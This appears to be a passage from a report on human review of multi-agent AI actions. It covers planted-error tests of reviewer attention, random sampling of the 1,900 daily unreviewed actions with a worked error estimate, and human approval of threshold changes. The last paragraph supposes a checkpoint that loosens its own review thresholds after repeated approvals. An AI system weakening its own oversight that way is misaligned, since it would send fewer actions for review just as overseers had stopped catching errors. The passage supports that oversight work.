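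A low correction rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped looking, so before relaxing a rule, the company should plant errors and check how many the reviewers catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends running this test under the normal workload, since people may catch more when they have plenty of time. A second person with enough time should also recheck a few approvals and a few refusals.

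Held actions provide no evidence about errors below the thresholds, so the company also has to check a random sample of the 1,900 actions a day that run without review. Checking 2 percent, or 38 a day, adds almost four hours to the reviewers' daily 10. If four of the 760 actions checked in a month were wrong, the best estimate would be 200 errors among all 38,000 unreviewed actions, with a plausible range of roughly 50 to 500. If all four involved a new delivery address, the company could start holding address changes. It should check the sample while free cancellation is still available.

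The checkpoint shouldn't loosen its own thresholds in response to repeated approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that these may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A system that learned from approvals like those Yu and colleagues recorded would have sent fewer actions for review just as reviewers were commenting less. A person should approve each threshold change after seeing the sampled errors and the results of the planted-error tests.
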